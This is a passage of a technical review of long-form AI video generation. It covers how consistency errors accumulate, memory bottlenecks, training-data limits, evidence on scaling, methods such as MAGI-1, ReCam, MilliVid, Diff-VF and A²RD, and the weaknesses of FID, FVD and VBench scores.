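A still image of a woman in a coat can be convincing with any number of buttons, but a video must keep the number the same as she turns, walks and passes through shadow. Details that the viewer cannot see yet must also be consistent. *MILLIVID* (Chandratreya, Charatan et al., 2026) gives the example of a street sign that is too far away to read. As the camera approaches, the lettering becomes legible, so the model must generate specific words and keep them the same in later frames. If one part of the system sharpens the distant sign to read "stop" while another part extends the video towards a sign that reads "go", the video is inconsistent even though each frame may look fine.

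Objects also leave the view and return, sometimes in a different state. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 reference clips in which the camera turns away from a changing object, such as pouring powder, and later turns back. Ten models tried to reproduce the clips from the first frame and a text description, and seven of them also received control signals such as the camera's path. The main score is the share of frames after the camera's return in which a detection program finds the object, weighted by the program's confidence. The best model scored 0.58 out of 1, although the score requires only a recognizable object, not the right amount of powder. The third-best model scored 0.33, but it barely moved the camera, so the object never left the view. The ten models did not include leading commercial systems such as Sora, Veo or Kling, so the results are better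 evidence of the problem's difficulty than of how well the best products handle it.

A single frame also can't show momentum. A picture of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. *MAGI-1* (Sand AI, 2025), a report on a model that generates video in one-second pieces, illustrates this with a paintbrush on a rotating platform. When the model continued the scene from a single frame, it got the rotation wrong, but when it had the preceding video, it matched the real footage. The developers chose this example, but the limitation is general because speed is visible only across several frames.

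Contact between objects makes the task harder because the outcome of one event is the starting point of the next. If a rolling ball knocks a block off a table, the block's fall depends on its speed and direction after the collision. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally did worse on such chains of events than on scenes governed by a single law. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), the best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100.

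Finally, causes have to come before effects. Most generators remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, and attention runs both forwards and backwards in time. This helps consistency, since the model can adjust the opening to suit the ending, but nothing in the design prevents a vase from cracking before the ball reaches it. The model has to learn the order of events from examples, and a correct sequence doesn't establish that it has. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple may fall in a generated video because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt mentioned the fall.

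### How errors accumulate

Attention over a long video takes a lot of computation, so many systems use autoregressive rollout, generating the video one piece at a time and conditioning each piece on those before it. Suppose each piece lasts five seconds and keeps the main character's appearance with probability $p = 0.99$. The chance that $n$ pieces in a row all keep it is $p^n$. A five-minute video takes 60 pieces, and $0.99^{60}$ is about 0.55. A two-hour video takes 1,440 pieces, and the chance falls to about one in two million.

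For an even chance over two hours, $p$ must be $0.5^{1/1440}$, or about 99.95%. That allows one failure in roughly 2,080 pieces instead of one in 100.

| Length | Pieces | 99% per piece | 99.9% per piece | 99.95% per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 | 89% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 55% | 94% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 2.7% | 70% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 1,440 | 0.00005% | 24% | 49% |

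Tests on short clips can hardly distinguish the last two columns. In 500 clips, the expected number of failures is 0.5 at 99.9% and 0.25 at 99.95%, so both models would probably look perfect.

The calculation assumes that each piece has the same chance of failing, whatever happened earlier, and that a single failure ruins the whole video. Real models differ from these assumptions in ways that can make the outlook better or worse.

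Some characters are easier than others. Suppose that half of them never fail and the other half succeed on 98% of pieces. The average for a first piece is still 99%, but the chance of getting through five minutes is now 65%, and for two hours it is 50%, since the easy characters never fail. An average success rate on short clips is therefore a poor guide to long videos unless one also knows how the failures are distributed among characters.

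Errors also affect later pieces. During training, the model usually sees real earlier frames, but during a rollout it sees its own, with their small faults. *Pyramid Forcing* (2026) describes how these faults grow along the chain until colours and content drift. *TriTD* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total error of $C$ pieces, in which a new error in piece $c$ counts with the weight

$$w_c = \frac{1-L^{\,C-c+1}}{1-L}$$

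$L$ is the largest factor by which an error in the earlier frames can grow as it passes into the next piece. Over 60 pieces with $L=0.9$, an error in the first piece counts about ten times as much as one in the last. With $L=1.05$, it counts about 350 times as much. The formula rests on an idealized model of error and gives only an upper bound, but it shows why a fault in the opening seconds can matter so much. In line with this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, compared real footage with short stretches of long videos from four systems and found that the difference grew later in the videos.

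Memory of earlier frames breaks the independence assumption in a helpful way, because it makes failures reversible. If the coat turns blue in one piece, a model that still has the opening shot can turn it green again in the next. If it succeeded half the time, about 2% of pieces would be wrong, or about 28 scattered over two hours. If the model could never correct the color, the coat would become permanently wrong after about eight minutes on average.

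In *Recast the Past*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenes in which a person leaves the frame and comes back after at least five seconds. One model, FramePack-F1, keeps the first frame of the video and a few seconds of recent ones. It scored 3.95 for consistent clothing when the person had appeared in the first frame, and 1.25 when they had not. The team's own model, which keeps a condensed record of the whole history, scored 4.50 and 3.57 in the same two cases. Still, in tests where the camera returned to a place, its quality sometimes fell on the second or third visit.

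Wang and colleagues call the underlying limit the memory bottleneck and define it for piece $k$ as

$$MB_k = I(\text{Output}_k;\,\text{Past}_k \mid \text{Input}_k)$$

A model that generates video piece by piece may not receive all the information about the earlier video that would help it predict the next piece. If the camera tilts up from a street to an empty sky and back down, a model given only the sky frames has almost no information about the street. In a simplified setting, with three yes-or-no variables standing for past, input and output, researchers proved that no amount of training data removes the resulting error. Giving the model more of the earlier video does reduce it. In a maze game, a model with 16 frames of memory correctly recalled 52% of scenes from within those frames, 3% from 16 to 48 frames back, and none from further back. With 112 frames of memory, it recalled 48%,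 28% and 23% for the same three ranges.

More memory requires more computation, and it can also hurt picture quality. Among versions that compressed their memory, those that recalled more lost quality faster, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the old frames. A model also may not use the history it has. Chandratreya and colleagues found that FramePack largely failed to recall things that had gone out of view, even when they were still in its compressed memory. They suspect that a model trained to predict only the next moment learns to rely on the latest frame.

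### The limits of training videos

There is plenty of video on the internet, but good descriptions are much rarer for video than for images, and most of it needs heavy cleaning. Sand AI started with tens of petabytes of raw videos and images for MAGI-1. Software first cut the videos into single shots, because a model that trains across cuts may learn that a kitchen can turn into a beach in one frame. The software missed some gradual transitions, so a second program compared sampled frames and removed clips whose content changed too much. Other filters removed subtitles, logos, slideshows, shaky handheld footage and narrators' faces in the corner of the screen. Wan's builders discarded about half their material in the first of four cleaning steps. They also cut down on interviews, which contain little motion, and excluded crowded street scenes as too confusing to learn from. Excluding these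 scenes may leave models with too few examples of people constantly passing behind one another.

Compression damages video in ways that are difficult to filter out. Uncompressed 1920 by 1080 video at 24 frames a second takes about 1,200 megabits a second. Web video at that size often uses around 6, a reduction of about 99.5%. Compression software saves the most data by simplifying fine texture and fast motion, which leaves blocks and smears where accurate training examples matter most.

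Captions are another weakness. Both teams had AI models write them, as developers of image generators do, but MAGI-1's captioning model saw only 4 to 12 frames per clip. For a 16-second clip, that is less than one frame per second, so a ball could bounce twice between frames without the bounces appearing in the caption.

Both teams also rely heavily on still images, which teach a model what objects look like but not how they move. Wan trained on images alone before training on video, and MAGI-1 trained on four images for every video. The teams use images partly because long videos slow training so much that the model processes fewer examples.

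Training clips are also short. Wan trained on five-second clips, and MAGI-1 on clips of up to 8 seconds, later 16. Cutting films into single shots makes training cleaner but removes most of the evidence that a person in one scene is the same person in the next. Chandratreya and colleagues found no existing collection with enough long videos that record the camera's movements and show things repeatedly leaving the view and returning, so they made 200,000 videos of 1,024 frames each from the video game Minecraft. Ma and colleagues collected 2 million general videos for training, but these lasted only 5 to 60 seconds.

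### How far scale alone can go

There is evidence that larger models and more training will overcome these problems, as they have overcome many others. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* describes leading generators as having physical coherence that nobody programmed into them. In *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026), the recent generator Seedance 2.0 passed 89.3% of checks on perspective and rigid shape, while Sora and HunyuanVideo showed strong distortions. But such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in design and training data.

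Comparing sizes within one model family comes closer to isolating the effect of scale. *Principia* (2026) compared sizes in two families, testing whether motion follows physical laws. Going from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised Wan2.2's score by 0.40 on friction and 0.32 on gravity, but lowered it by 0.05 on momentum. Going from 2 to 14 billion improved Cosmos-2.5 on friction, inertia and pendulums, but made it slightly worse on momentum, gravity and bouncing. The small declines may be noise, but Cosmos-2.5's failure to improve on momentum after a sevenfold increase in size is some evidence against the view that scale is enough.

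In the most controlled test, Guo, Wu and colleagues (*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, 2026) trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch to generate videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube going through nine prescribed turns. Only three faces are visible at any time, so 12 of the 24 stickers are hidden. The starting position and the turns determine every later frame, and a program can check each sticker.

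The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they could get the colours right. A model with 270 million parameters needed about 17 times as much computation to produce a correct frame as to produce a realistic one. Scale helped, but with diminishing returns. The largest model eventually got all the visible stickers right in 83.7% of the frames that followed a turn, but increasing the training set of a 120-million-parameter model from 5 to 8 million videos raised its accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.3%. No model of any size that generated all the frames together ever got all nine turns of a sequence right.

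The video models failed mainly at keeping track of the hidden faces of the cube, rather than at learning its rules. A network of only 2.8 million parameters that predicted sticker colours directly, without generating images, was right at least 94% of the time after 20 turns. Making all six faces visible also helped the piece-by-piece model greatly. The cube is a toy world and commercial generators are far larger, so these percentages do not carry over to them. But the experimental conditions rule out bad data as the reason the videos could look right and still be wrong.

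Two of the difficulties in long video would remain even if models of this kind kept improving with size. A larger network does not reduce the number of token pairs, so once attention accounts for most of the computation, a hundred times as much computation allows only about ten times the length. And according to Wang and colleagues' result, more training cannot recover information that never reaches the model. Overcoming these limits requires a different design, or enough computation for the model to attend to the whole video.

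More direct training can also substitute for model size. When Guo and colleagues trained their smallest model to predict the colours of all the stickers as well as the video, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%, matching a video-only model with 550 million parameters while using about a thirtieth of the computation. They caution that these hand-made labels may not work beyond the cube. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, using 1.5 million training examples made in 3D software to teach models that hidden objects continue to exist.

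## Experiments on keeping video coherent

Developers first made models that generate a whole clip of five or ten seconds at once and keep it consistent. They then tried to extend such clips to minutes while keeping the same people and places.

### Attention across space and time

Many early video diffusion models were image generators with extra layers for time. *Diff-VF* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on lengthening videos, explains that developers usually started from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make up for the shortage of training video. These models alternate between attention layers that compare tokens within a frame and attention layers that compare tokens at the same position in different frames.

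Separate attention of this kind is cheap. If a clip's latent has $F$ layers in time and $P$ tokens in each, the numbers of comparisons are

$$\text{separate: } FP\,(F+P) \qquad \text{joint: } (FP)^2$$

For Wan's usual clip, with $F=21$ and $P=3{,}600$, separate attention would need about 274 million comparisons. Joint attention, which compares every token with every other, needs 5.7 billion, 21 times as many.

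The saving makes it harder to keep moving objects consistent. When a cyclist crosses the picture, the layers for time compare the cyclist in one frame with empty road in the next. Information about the colour of the cyclist's jersey can pass between frames only indirectly, through other tokens. Joint attention, also called 3D attention, compares the jersey in both frames directly. Wan and HunyuanVideo, another open model, both use it. They also had more training data than their predecessors, so their better results can't be attributed to joint attention alone.

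As with still images, developers save computation by starting training at low resolution. Sand AI trained the 4.5-billion-parameter version of MAGI-1 on images and videos together in three stages, with videos 360, 480 and then 720 pixels high. It moved to the next stage when the generated videos stopped visibly improving. The 24-billion-parameter version started at 256 pixels. According to *MAGI-1*, the first stage mainly teaches motion and the content of scenes. A model for short clips can also take fairly little computation to train. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than ten million clips in under 100,000 hours of chip time, with quality that its developers call competitive.

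### A small clip first, then a large one

Sand AI's next model, *MAGI-2 Preview*, released in August 2026, makes ten-second clips with sound in two stages. A large model first generates the clip at 512 by 896 pixels, then a smaller model, the refiner, increases the resolution to 1088 by 1920. The final clip has about 4.6 times as many pixels, so full attention would need about 21 times as many comparisons at every step. The two-stage design avoids running the large model at that resolution. The large model's files take up 228 gigabytes, and the refiner's take up 14.

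This is the cascaded upsampling used for still images, except that the fine texture the refiner adds must also stay the same from frame to frame, or a brick wall will shimmer. The refiner also keeps the first stage's motion, so if a hand passes through a cup in the small clip, sharpening will only make the mistake clearer.

### Mixture of experts

MAGI-2 Preview has 114 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token. Its mixture-of-experts design replaces one large network in the transformer with many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The experts process each token separately, after attention has exchanged information between tokens.

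ComfyUI Wiki's article *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026) describes the model's architecture. Each token is a list of 3,072 numbers. In 36 of its 40 layers, the model splits this list into 12 parts of 256, each with its own router and pool of 256 experts. The router picks the six highest-scoring experts, and each expands the part's 256 numbers to 1,280 and reduces them to 256 again. Each of these layers therefore has 12 × 256 = 3,072 experts and uses 12 × 6 = 72 of them per token, or about 2.3%. With nearly a million parameters each, the experts account for roughly 109 billion of the model's 114 billion parameters.

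A token from a patch of water can therefore use different parameters from a token in a face, and the model can store much more than a six-billion-parameter model while doing a similar amount of computation per token. This does not save memory, because all the parameters still have to be available, and the program needs eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips to run. A mixture of experts also does not reduce the number of comparisons in attention, so it does much more to increase the information a model can hold about the world than the length of video it can make. MAGI-2 Preview supports only ten-second videos.

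### Learning 4K video from still images

Wan2.2 was trained at up to about 1280 by 720 pixels. 4K video has roughly nine times as many pixels per frame, so training on it directly would take an enormous amount of computation. Wu and colleagues tried to teach the model to generate 4K video with ViBe, which trains only on still images.

Simply continuing Wan2.2's training on large images made its videos noisy. The model was learning two things together: how to make larger pictures, which the researchers wanted, and how to make single pictures instead of videos, which they did not. To separate the two, they used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small correction $\Delta$ to add to them. The training has two stages:

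$$W_1 = W_0 + \Delta_1 \quad\text{(small images)}, \qquad W_2 = W_1 + \Delta_2 \quad\text{(large images)}$$

The first correction, $\Delta_1$, adapts the model to still images at a familiar size. That change is already in place when the second stage begins, so the second correction, $\Delta_2$, mainly has to learn the larger size. To make videos, the program discards $\Delta_1$ and uses $W_0 + \Delta_2$. The two changes may not separate this cleanly, so the method needs a test.

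Training took about a day on one chip and used only 2,300 images, which came from an image generator. Wu and colleagues then scored 4K videos by averaging six measures from VBench, a set of automatic tests for video.

| Method at 3840 by 2176 pixels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wan2.2 run directly at this size | 65.5 |
| ViBe without the two-stage training | 66.0 |
| ViBe without its mix of local and global attention | 69.1 |
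| ViBe without training to restore blurred detail | 70.8 |
| Upscale-A-Video, which enlarges Wan2.2's ordinary output | 73.5 |
| CineScale, trained on real high-resolution video | 73.6 |
| ViBe | 74.4 |

The ablation rows, which score incomplete versions of ViBe, are good evidence that the two-stage training matters, because without it the model scores barely better than the unmodified one. ViBe's lead over competing methods is much smaller, at less than a point. In a separate comparison, 35 participants chose ViBe's videos most often for attractiveness, detail and fit to the prompt.

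An ablation's result applies only to the base model the researchers used. Nobody outside Google can retrain Veo with a part removed, and Google's engineers may have handled the same problem differently. Experiments on open models therefore show which methods can work, but provide little evidence about how the strongest closed models behave or why.

### Autoregressive rollout, step by step

None of these methods makes a video longer. In 2025, Elmoghany, Ahmed and colleagues wrote in *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* that the best methods produced only 5 to 16 seconds, and that characters and layouts were hard to keep consistent in longer videos. The usual way past this limit is autoregressive rollout. MAGI-1 does this in one-second chunks of 24 frames.

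1. The program starts with one chunk of pure noise and begins to remove the noise.
2. When that chunk is partly clean, the program adds another chunk of noise after it. The new chunk can use information from the earlier one, but not the reverse.
3. It adds further chunks in the same way. Up to four are in progress at once, and the earliest is always the cleanest.
4. When a chunk is finished, the decoder turns it into frames, which a viewer can watch while the rest is still being made. The program keeps the chunk's intermediate results so that later chunks can use them without repeating the work.
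5. Another chunk of noise joins the end, and the process continues for as long as the user wants.

Frames can attend to both earlier and later frames within their own chunk, but only to earlier chunks outside it. The model trains on the same arrangement, with more noise in later chunks. Extending a video is then the same task with some chunks already clean, and animating a photograph is the same task with one clean frame. Each chunk can also have its own prompt. In one example lasting nearly 30 seconds, a man fires a rose from a pistol, the rose becomes a bird, and he closes a pair of curtains.

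The computation per chunk stays constant if the program limits the model's input to a fixed number of earlier chunks, for instance eight one-second chunks. The last second of a five-minute video then draws directly on the eight seconds before it, but not on the first 291.

Sand AI also varied this limit as the model removed noise. When it hid the earlier video only in the noisiest steps, the model cut to a new shot but kept the same objects. When it hid the earlier video only in the later steps, the layout stayed but the details of the objects changed. These are selected examples, but they fit with how diffusion models settle the layout early and the detail late.

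### How drift arises

Suppose a model generates video in one-second chunks and makes one chunk slightly too dark. In real footage, the light at the end of one second nearly always matches the light at the start of the next, so the model has learned to carry brightness over. It therefore continues the mistake as if it were part of the scene. The next chunk starts too dark and may add an error of its own. If each chunk lost 2% of its brightness, nobody would notice the change from one second to the next, but after a minute only about 30% of the original brightness would be left.

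The model has not learned to correct such errors because it trained on real earlier frames rather than its own output, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Sand AI tried to fix this by adding up to 5% noise to the clean chunks during training, so that the model would learn to work with imperfect context.

Guidance can also cause drift. Besides the usual guidance towards the prompt, MAGI-1 has a setting for how strongly earlier chunks influence the next one. The shape of a plume of smoke did not quite match from one chunk to the next at the ordinary strength of 1.0, but it did at 1.5. Higher settings could oversaturate the colours or freeze the picture. Even with the chosen settings, videos longer than about five seconds gradually developed garish colours and checkerboard patterns, which *MAGI-1* attributes to overly strong guidance.

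Weakening the guidance throughout brought back the flicker. Sand AI instead kept it strong for the first 30% of denoising. By then the content was already visible, and Sand AI returned the influence of earlier chunks to 1.0 and switched off the prompt guidance. In its example, a 16-second video no longer had serious faults.

### ReCam: blurring the recent past, keeping the distant past

Ma and colleagues built ReCam on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 to deal with both drift and forgetting. It extends a video by 40 frames at a time, or 2.5 seconds at 16 frames a second.

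To limit drift, ReCam adds noise to the most recent context while it generates the new frames. Both start as pure noise, but the context becomes clean sooner. If $u$ falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the steps, the share of noise in each is

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,u}{1+(s-1)\,u}$$

with $s=2$ for the context and $s=5$ for the new frames. Halfway through, the context is 67% noise and the new frames are 83% noise. With a fifth of the steps left, the figures are 33% and 56%. The context is therefore always clear enough to guide the new frames, but in the early steps, when the overall look of the scene takes shape, it is too noisy to pass on a slight change in colour. The very first frame of the video stays clean throughout as a fixed reference.

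Ma and colleagues tested different amounts of noise by comparing the first and last two seconds of each video. In the table, a negative change means quality fell. The movement column gives VBench's "dynamic degree", which is higher when more videos contain substantial motion.

| Setting for the context | Change in image quality | Change in aesthetic quality | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ($s=0$) | −0.035 | −0.055 | 47.7 |
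| $s=1$ | −0.001 | −0.049 | 46.3 |
| $s=2$ (chosen) | −0.001 | −0.034 | 44.9 |
| As noisy as the new frames ($s=5$) | −0.001 | −0.026 | 42.3 |

Adding more noise to the context reduced drift but also reduced movement, probably because the noise obscured how things had been moving. Noise did not eliminate drift. In one example of a mountain lake, the colours changed with or without noise, but only the version with clean context became far too dark.

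For the distant past, ReCam stores a compressed record of the whole video. An ordinary token covers 2 by 2 cells in one layer of the latent, while a memory token covers 8 by 8 cells in two layers, which is 32 times as much. At 832 by 448 pixels, this shrinks a minute of video from about 349,000 tokens to about 11,000. Each memory token starts from 2,048 numbers and the model's tokens have 5,120, so there is room to keep the detail. The model learns during ordinary training how to pack each block of cells into a token and when to use it. With a minute of history, the model needs about as much memory as it does for a standard five-second clip.

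On VBench-Long, the version of VBench for longer videos, ReCam scored 80.1 for 30-second videos, narrowly ahead of FramePack at 79.5 and MAGI-1 at 78.5. FramePack scored slightly higher than ReCam for keeping the subject and background consistent, but its videos had less than half as much movement (16.8 against 36.4).

The methods differ more clearly in the test where people leave the picture and come back. An AI judge compared one image from before the person left with one from after they returned, and rated how well the clothing matched from 1 to 5. ReCam averaged 4.09, and the best of six rivals, LingBot-World-Fast, averaged 3.03. Both had access to the full 15 seconds of history, so access alone does not explain the difference. ReCam's memory may not explain all of it either, because the two models also differ in size and training. The test had only 64 cases, and the judge did not rate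 those in which the person failed to reappear.

ReCam did less well when the camera turned away from a scene and back. On one measure of this, 0 means the returning view and the original are no more alike than other views equally far apart in time, and 1 means they are as alike as neighbouring frames. For the general appearance of the scene, ReCam scored 0.65 and HY-WorldPlay scored 0.90. HY-WorldPlay uses the camera's position to find old frames that show the same place, so its higher score suggests that an explicit record of geometry is still useful for this task.

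### MilliVid: deciding the future in outline

To address forgetting, Chandratreya and colleagues built MilliVid, a model that generates a rough version of a long stretch of video before filling in the details.

The distant street sign described earlier illustrates the difficulty. Sharpening the view and moving the camera closer can each determine the sign's lettering. If a system extends the video in rough form and then sharpens each frame using only the frames before it, the lettering it gives the distant sign may not match the lettering in the later close-up.

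MilliVid avoids this by conditioning each decision on the results of the other. It extends the rough video with the latest fully detailed frames in its context, so a sign that already reads "stop" has to keep reading "stop". When it sharpens a frame, its context includes the rough version of the frames to come.

The rough versions come from an autoencoder that encodes a 256-by-256-pixel frame at four levels of detail, using 256, 64, 16 or 4 tokens. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the full frame from just one level, chosen at random. The four-token level therefore learns to store the layout of the scene and leave out exact textures. When the researchers instead made the coarser levels by averaging the finest one, as ordinary image shrinking does, the decoder could produce only a blur.

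The levels let the model cover very different lengths of time with the same number of tokens. With 768 tokens, it can generate 3 frames in full detail or 192 in outline. The context has four 768-token portions, one at each level, and reaches back 255 frames. The total is 3,840 tokens, while the same 255 frames in full detail would take 65,280.

The researchers tested MilliVid on Minecraft videos in which the player often returns to the same place. Each model received the opening frames and the player's moves, then generated 768 more frames. In the last two-thirds of these, software found an average of 62 matching points between MilliVid's frames and the real recording, compared with 7 for FramePack with the same number of tokens and 5 for an ordinary rollout in full detail. Near the start, the counts were much closer, at 166 for MilliVid, 139 for FramePack and 145 for the ordinary rollout.

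Researchers suspected that a video model trained to predict only the next moment ignores older context. To test this in an ablation, they trained a version of FramePack that also had to predict a rough outline of the distant future, though it did not use those predictions when generating videos. It was more consistent than the original over some lengths of time, even with about half as much context. This is fair evidence that consistency depends on the training task as well as the amount of context.

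Another ablation gave FramePack MilliVid's four-level latents but not MilliVid's rollout method. FramePack's videos became less consistent and their image quality fell, so the latents helped only as part of the whole design. MilliVid has not been tested on realistic video, and its new kind of latent makes it difficult to add to a large existing model such as Wan.

### Stretching a short-clip model without training

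Diff-VF makes videos three or four times as long as the base model's clips and needs no further training. Yang and colleagues applied it to LaVie, which has separate attention for space and time, and to HunyuanVideo, which has joint attention. Some earlier methods change the layers that handle time, so they are hard to apply to joint-attention models, which have no separate layers for time. Diff-VF changes only the latents that go into and come out of the model, so it works with both kinds of model.

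With LaVie, it turns a 16-frame model into a 64-frame one in three ways. It starts the four sections of the video from similar noise, so that they show similar scenes. If $z_0$ is the noise for the opening section and $\epsilon_n$ is fresh noise, the noise for section $n$ is

$$z_n = \sqrt{1-w}\;z_0 + \sqrt{w}\;\epsilon_n$$

With $w=0.1$, the correlation between $z_n$ and $z_0$ is about 0.95. At each step, the program also divides the video into overlapping windows of 16 frames, removes some noise from each window, and blends the overlaps to avoid sudden jumps. It then forms other 16-frame clips from every fourth frame (1, 5, 9 and so on), so that the model compares moments that are far apart, and puts the frames back in order. These spread-out clips have more influence in the early steps, when the scene takes shape, and the ordinary windows have more later.

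The HunyuanVideo results show that a consistency score alone can be misleading. All the methods extended videos from the same 40 prompts.

| Method | Subject consistency | Movement | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo run for longer | 0.980 | 0.281 | 0.599 |
| RIFLEx | 0.986 | 0.141 | 0.581 |
| FreeNoise | 0.970 | 0.403 | 0.665 |
| FreeLong | 0.991 | 0.057 | 0.544 |
| Diff-VF | 0.959 | 0.441 | 0.629 |

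FreeLong was the most consistent because its videos hardly moved. Diff-VF had the most movement and the lowest consistency, so whether it is the best method depends on how much movement the user wants. A high movement score can also be misleading. LaVie scored 0.97 when Yang and colleagues simply used it to generate videos longer than those it was trained on, partly because the picture flickered.

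In the ablation on LaVie, removing the shared noise reduced the consistency score the most, from 0.916 to 0.887. Removing either of the other two parts lowered the score by less than 0.005, but caused visible jumps or a changing background in the example videos. Diff-VF adds no new knowledge to the model. It can make a clip several times longer, but it has no record of a character who left the picture long ago.

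### Assembling a long video from checked pieces

In September 2026, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented a system that keeps memory outside the video model. Several AI agents plan a video, generate it in pieces and check the results. Two of the papers behind the system describe how it works.

In *Co-Director*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system for making short advertisements. They observe that when separate programs work in sequence, an early mistake in the script or in a character's appearance spreads to everything after it. Their system therefore draws the opening frame of every scene before it makes any video. A language model that can process images examines these frames together, identifies the ones in which a face or product has changed, and has only those redrawn. Fixing a mistake in a still image takes much less computation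 than fixing it in a finished clip.

Do, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A²RD*, extend the idea to videos of several minutes. Their system uses Veo 3.1 for video, Nano Banana 2 for still images and Gemini 3 Flash for planning and checking. It first makes reference pictures of the characters and places, then repeats a cycle for each segment of about seven and a half seconds:

1. Retrieve the earlier frames and written notes that matter for this part of the story. The notes record what each person and object looks like, how it has changed, and where things are.
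2. Decide whether to let the scene run on freely from its opening frame or to fix a closing frame as well. A fixed closing frame is useful when the next segment is set somewhere else.
3. Generate any new boundary frames, score them on eight points such as whether a character still looks the same, and edit or redo the poor ones.
4. Generate the video, score it on ten points, revise the prompt and try again if necessary.
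5. Save the best version and update the notes.

This cycle can correct a fault before it carries over into the next segment, which an ordinary rollout cannot do. It can also take a lot of computation, because each segment may need up to six attempts. A five-minute video with 40 segments could require 240 clips.

For one-minute videos, seven evaluators gave the system an average of 4.68 out of 5 for consistency, smooth transitions and storytelling. The best rival system, VideoMemory, scored 3.93. A method with no memory, which starts each clip from the last frame of the previous one, scored 3.92. Elaborate methods therefore don't always do much better than simple ones, at least when the whole minute takes place in one scene.

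Some of A²RD's improvement over VideoMemory came from making more attempts. On an automatic measure of consistency, A²RD scored 0.78 and VideoMemory scored 0.65. When VideoMemory could also choose the best of an equal number of attempts, its score rose to 0.71, closing almost half the gap. The remaining gap is better evidence for A²RD's design. The automatic scores for storytelling deserve more caution because they came from Gemini 3 Pro, a close relative of the model that A²RD uses for checking.

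*Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) describes a similar division of work. A "Director Agent" writes the screenplay, chooses what to retrieve from memory and reviews each shot, while the video model only generates the video.

Do and colleagues also made a rare measurement of a leading closed model over several minutes, using five-minute stories in which people and places disappear for at least ten segments before they return. Veo 3.1 with simple chaining scored 0.33 for character consistency, compared with 0.51 on one-minute scenes. The full system, A²RD, scored 0.44, down from 0.74. Some of the drop may be legitimate, since the stories sometimes require a character to change clothes or appearance. But A²RD's lead over the best rival also shrank, from 0.16 to 0.06, so its memory and repeated checks helped much less with the long stories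 than with a single continuous scene.

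## Automatic scores and physics tests

Most of the scores quoted so far came from software, because paying people to watch thousands of clips is slow and expensive. Each kind of score measures only part of what makes a video convincing, and some scores can improve while the videos get worse.

### Comparing whole collections

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. A program passes every picture through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. For each collection it calculates the average of every feature, $\mu$, and a table $\Sigma$ of how the features vary and how they vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated pictures, the distance is

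$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or typical spread. Suppose the feature averages 10 in photographs with a spread of 3, and 12 in generated pictures with a spread of 2. The FID is 4 + 1 = 5. If further training brings the generated average to 10.5 and the spread to 2.8, the FID falls to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

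Suppose that one generated picture in 50 shows a hand with six fingers, and that the extra finger raises the feature by 1. Correcting all of these hands would lower the average only from 10.5 to 10.48 and the FID by about 0.02, although a viewer would notice the extra finger at once. Even an FID of zero would not prove that the collections match, because the formula uses only averages and spreads. If half of the generated pictures had a value of 7 and the other half 13, their average would be 10 and their spread 3, as in the photographs, even though none of them would have a value near 10.

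Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to features from a network trained to recognize actions in short clips. It has the same weaknesses, and it can also miss physical errors because it compares whole collections of clips. Suppose a model is given 200 starting frames, half showing a ball about to roll left and half a ball about to roll right. If it reversed the direction every time, the collection would still contain 100 clips of each kind, so FVD might barely change. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* also notes that FVD does not penalize implausible actions. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that automatic scores of this kind correlate only weakly with human perception.

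### Scoring one quality at a time

VBench, which dates from 2024, gives a video model separate scores for qualities such as subject consistency, smooth motion, flicker and fit to the prompt. For subject consistency, a recognition network turns each of the clip's $T$ frames into a list of features $d_t$, scaled so that two identical lists have a product of 1. The score compares every frame with the first frame and with the one before it:

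$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle d_1, d_t\rangle + \langle d_{t-1}, d_t\rangle\right)$$

A video of one photograph repeated 120 times scores a perfect 1. A video of a woman turning her head scores lower, even if nothing is wrong with it, because her profile has different features from her face seen from the front. Motion smoothness has a similar bias because missing frames are easiest to reconstruct when nothing moves. The program removes every other frame, has another network fill the gaps, and checks how well the result matches the frames it removed.

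These scores therefore mean little without VBench's dynamic degree. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, FramePack's videos moved the least and had the best scores for subject consistency and smoothness. All seven models scored between 98.5 and 99.5 for smoothness, so that measure hardly distinguishes current models.

VBench++ extends VBench with tests for videos made from a starting image, and VBench-2.0 adds tests of common sense and physical plausibility. Rädsch and colleagues point out that none of these suites directly tests whether a generated clip continues a real experiment correctly.

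### Asking a model to continue a real experiment

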